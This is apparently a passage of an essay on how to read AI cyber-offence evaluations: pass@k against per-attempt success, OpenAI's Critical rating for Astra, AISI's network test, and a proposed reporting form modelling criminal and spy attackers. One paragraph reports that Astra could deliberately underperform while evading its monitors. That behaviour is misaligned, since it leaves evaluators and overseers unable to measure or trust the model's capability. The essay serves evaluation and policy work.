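The browser and operating-system tests are OpenAI's main evidence for this condition. OpenAI gave Astra the software's source code and a goal. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and turned one into a working exploit within 12 hours. The exploit let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. In the browser test, the experts, rather than Astra, noticed that the test copy lacked some protections, although an attacker would have found this out by trying the exploit on the released browser.

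The evidence for "many" and "hardened" is weaker. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", and it withholds product names and settings to protect users who haven't patched. On Sandbox Bench, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in that test were previously unknown, but the targets were software components that OpenAI normally surrounds with further protection. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular may have used different targets, smaller budgets or a stricter meaning of "hardened", so its result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's.

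The second condition includes carrying out the attack, and retries from a fresh start provide much less evidence about that. Testing it properly requires defenders who can respond and a network that keeps its state between attempts. Zero Energy, a company network described in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), comes closest so far. Its security design went through a review, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run. But nobody responded to the attacks, and a router error gave the model a head start.

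Whether this result meets the second condition depends on what "hardened" means. If it means well configured, Zero Energy is strong evidence, apart from the router error, but it doesn't test defenses that include staff who watch the network and respond. OpenAI should say which meaning it intends, because its definition doesn't mention detection or defenders.

A model can receive the rating by meeting only the first condition. OpenAI has since given the rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A company that sees "Critical" should assume that these models can produce dangerous exploits, but the rating alone is not evidence that they can beat its security team.

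### Ruling out a capability or forecasting harm

Supporters of any-success scores argue that a safety test should measure the most a model can do. Evaluators have limited time, while attackers can keep improving their methods for months after a release. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because longer runs, more training or different software around the model might reveal greater capability.

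Suppose a model carries out a dangerous attack in 5% of runs. An evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing no success in one attempt, a 60% chance in ten, and an 8% chance in 50. A developer who wants to rule out the capability should therefore allow many attempts and take a single success seriously.

OpenAI faced that decision in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It tightened security and delayed parts of the model's development and release. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. None of these steps required forecasting how many companies attackers would breach.

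Even many attempts may not show the most a model can do, because a model that refuses a task looks the same as one that can't do it unless the evaluators switch off its safeguards or count refusals separately. In its biology tests, OpenAI also calculates an upper limit by counting refusals as successes. Counting missing results as successes in the public version of SRE-Bench would raise Astra's score from 57% to 88%, which happens to match its single-attempt score with safeguards off.

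A model might also fail on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. If a model did this on every attempt, extra attempts wouldn't reveal its full ability.

Evaluators sometimes give a model more help than most attackers could. Few criminals could run a model without safeguards and give it 64 helper agents and the target's source code. A score can also be too high because the model has seen the answers in training. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and took control through a different published flaw that it recalled from training. Astra's 100% score is therefore not a lower bound on its ability to exploit new flaws.

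Critics of any-success scores, such as Lukošiūtė and Swanda, are usually asking instead how much harm to expect, which also depends on what attackers do and what it costs them. If criminals use the model with a 5% success rate once against each of 1,000 companies, they can expect 50 breaches. An insurer who mistook the model's pass@50 of 92.3% for the chance of a breach at each company would expect 923.

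The forecast also depends on who can use the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the quickest Zero Energy run at about $50, which many criminals could afford. But AISI had switched off the model's hacking safeguards, so the test doesn't show that a customer using the public version could do the same.

I think each side is right about its own decision. A developer deciding whether it can safely release a model should look for the ceiling, since a low average doesn't rule out a capability. An insurer, or a government estimating losses, needs the chance of success per real attack, the number of attacks and the harm each one causes, because a high ceiling is not enough to forecast breaches.

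### A short reporting form

Evaluators could serve both groups by publishing a short form for each attacker they have in mind alongside their usual scores. The form below describes an invented model with its safeguards off. The criminals want data from any company that uses a certain network appliance, while the spies want one company's research. Both start from the same newly published flaw.

| Item | Criminals | Spies |
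|---|---|---|
| Steps rehearsed | Writing the exploit | Writing the exploit |
| Offline attempts | Up to 30, each 10% likely to succeed | Up to 30, each 10% likely to succeed |
| Verifier | A harmless command runs on a freshly restarted copy | A harmless command runs on a freshly restarted copy |
| Carry-over rate | 20%: versions unknown | 60%: version and settings known |
| Live attempts after getting in | One per company, 30% likely to succeed | Repeated until success or lost access, each 30% likely to succeed |
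| Loss probability | Not needed, because they don't retry | 20%, 50% or 80% |
| Number of targets | 2,000 | 1 |
| Expected running cost | About $9,800 | About $210 |
| Result | About 115 breaches, or 5.7% per company | 39%, 27% or 20% chance of success |

The model has a 96% chance of producing a working exploit within 30 offline attempts. A press release would probably lead with that number, but neither attacker has a 96% chance of success against any given company. For the spies, the middle result is 96% × 60% × 46.2%, or about 27%, where 46.2% is the loss model's ceiling for a 30% success rate and a 50% loss probability.

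The 30% comes from an imagined test with active defenders, so it needs no further correction for attempts they stopped.

The costs are based on $20 per offline attempt and $25 per live attempt after the exploit works, and exclude staff and the appliance the attackers practise on. The criminals pay about $85 per breach. The spies' running cost is so small that a tenfold price rise would hardly matter to them.

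The form also shows which improvements in the model matter. Doubling the offline success rate from 10% to 20% raises the expected number of breaches only from 115 to 120, because the criminals were already likely to get an exploit. Doubling the live success rate from 30% to 60% raises the expected number of breaches from 115 to 230 and the spies' middle chance of success from 27% to 43%. A score based only on exploit writing would not reflect the second improvement.

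The form should give the time taken as well as the cost, because the same model can run at different speeds and prices. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a standard price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A fast mode costs twice as much and generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast. Spies on a monitored network might pay double to finish sooner, while criminals working through a long list of targets would have less reason to.

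The form should also name the model version. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a Mythos score describes an attacker who has got past the safeguards that Fable's users face.

Evaluators will often have to leave lines blank. For OpenAI's browser test, they could fill in the steps rehearsed, the time taken and the number of helper agents, but not the number of runs, the cost or how often the attack carries over to other people's computers. A blank line is more useful than a guess because readers can see what nobody has measured.

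### Signs of a misleading report

Some omissions and choices should make readers doubt that a score describes a real attack:

- The report gives a success rate but no k, or doesn't say whether the rate is an average or counts any success.
- The evaluators call the target live but reset it after failures, or let the agent reset it.
- The score combines partial progress from several attempts, so it may describe an attack that no single attempt completed.
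- The cost covers only the successful run, although the score counts the best of several.
- A table compares models that had different numbers of attempts, budgets or graders.
- An overall average hides a weak result. Astra's mean across the three categories of Atomic Challenges is 84%, which hides its 52% in evasion.
- The exploit worked on a copy with some protections missing, and the report doesn't say whether it also worked on the released version.
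- The report treats refusals as proof that the model lacks the skill.
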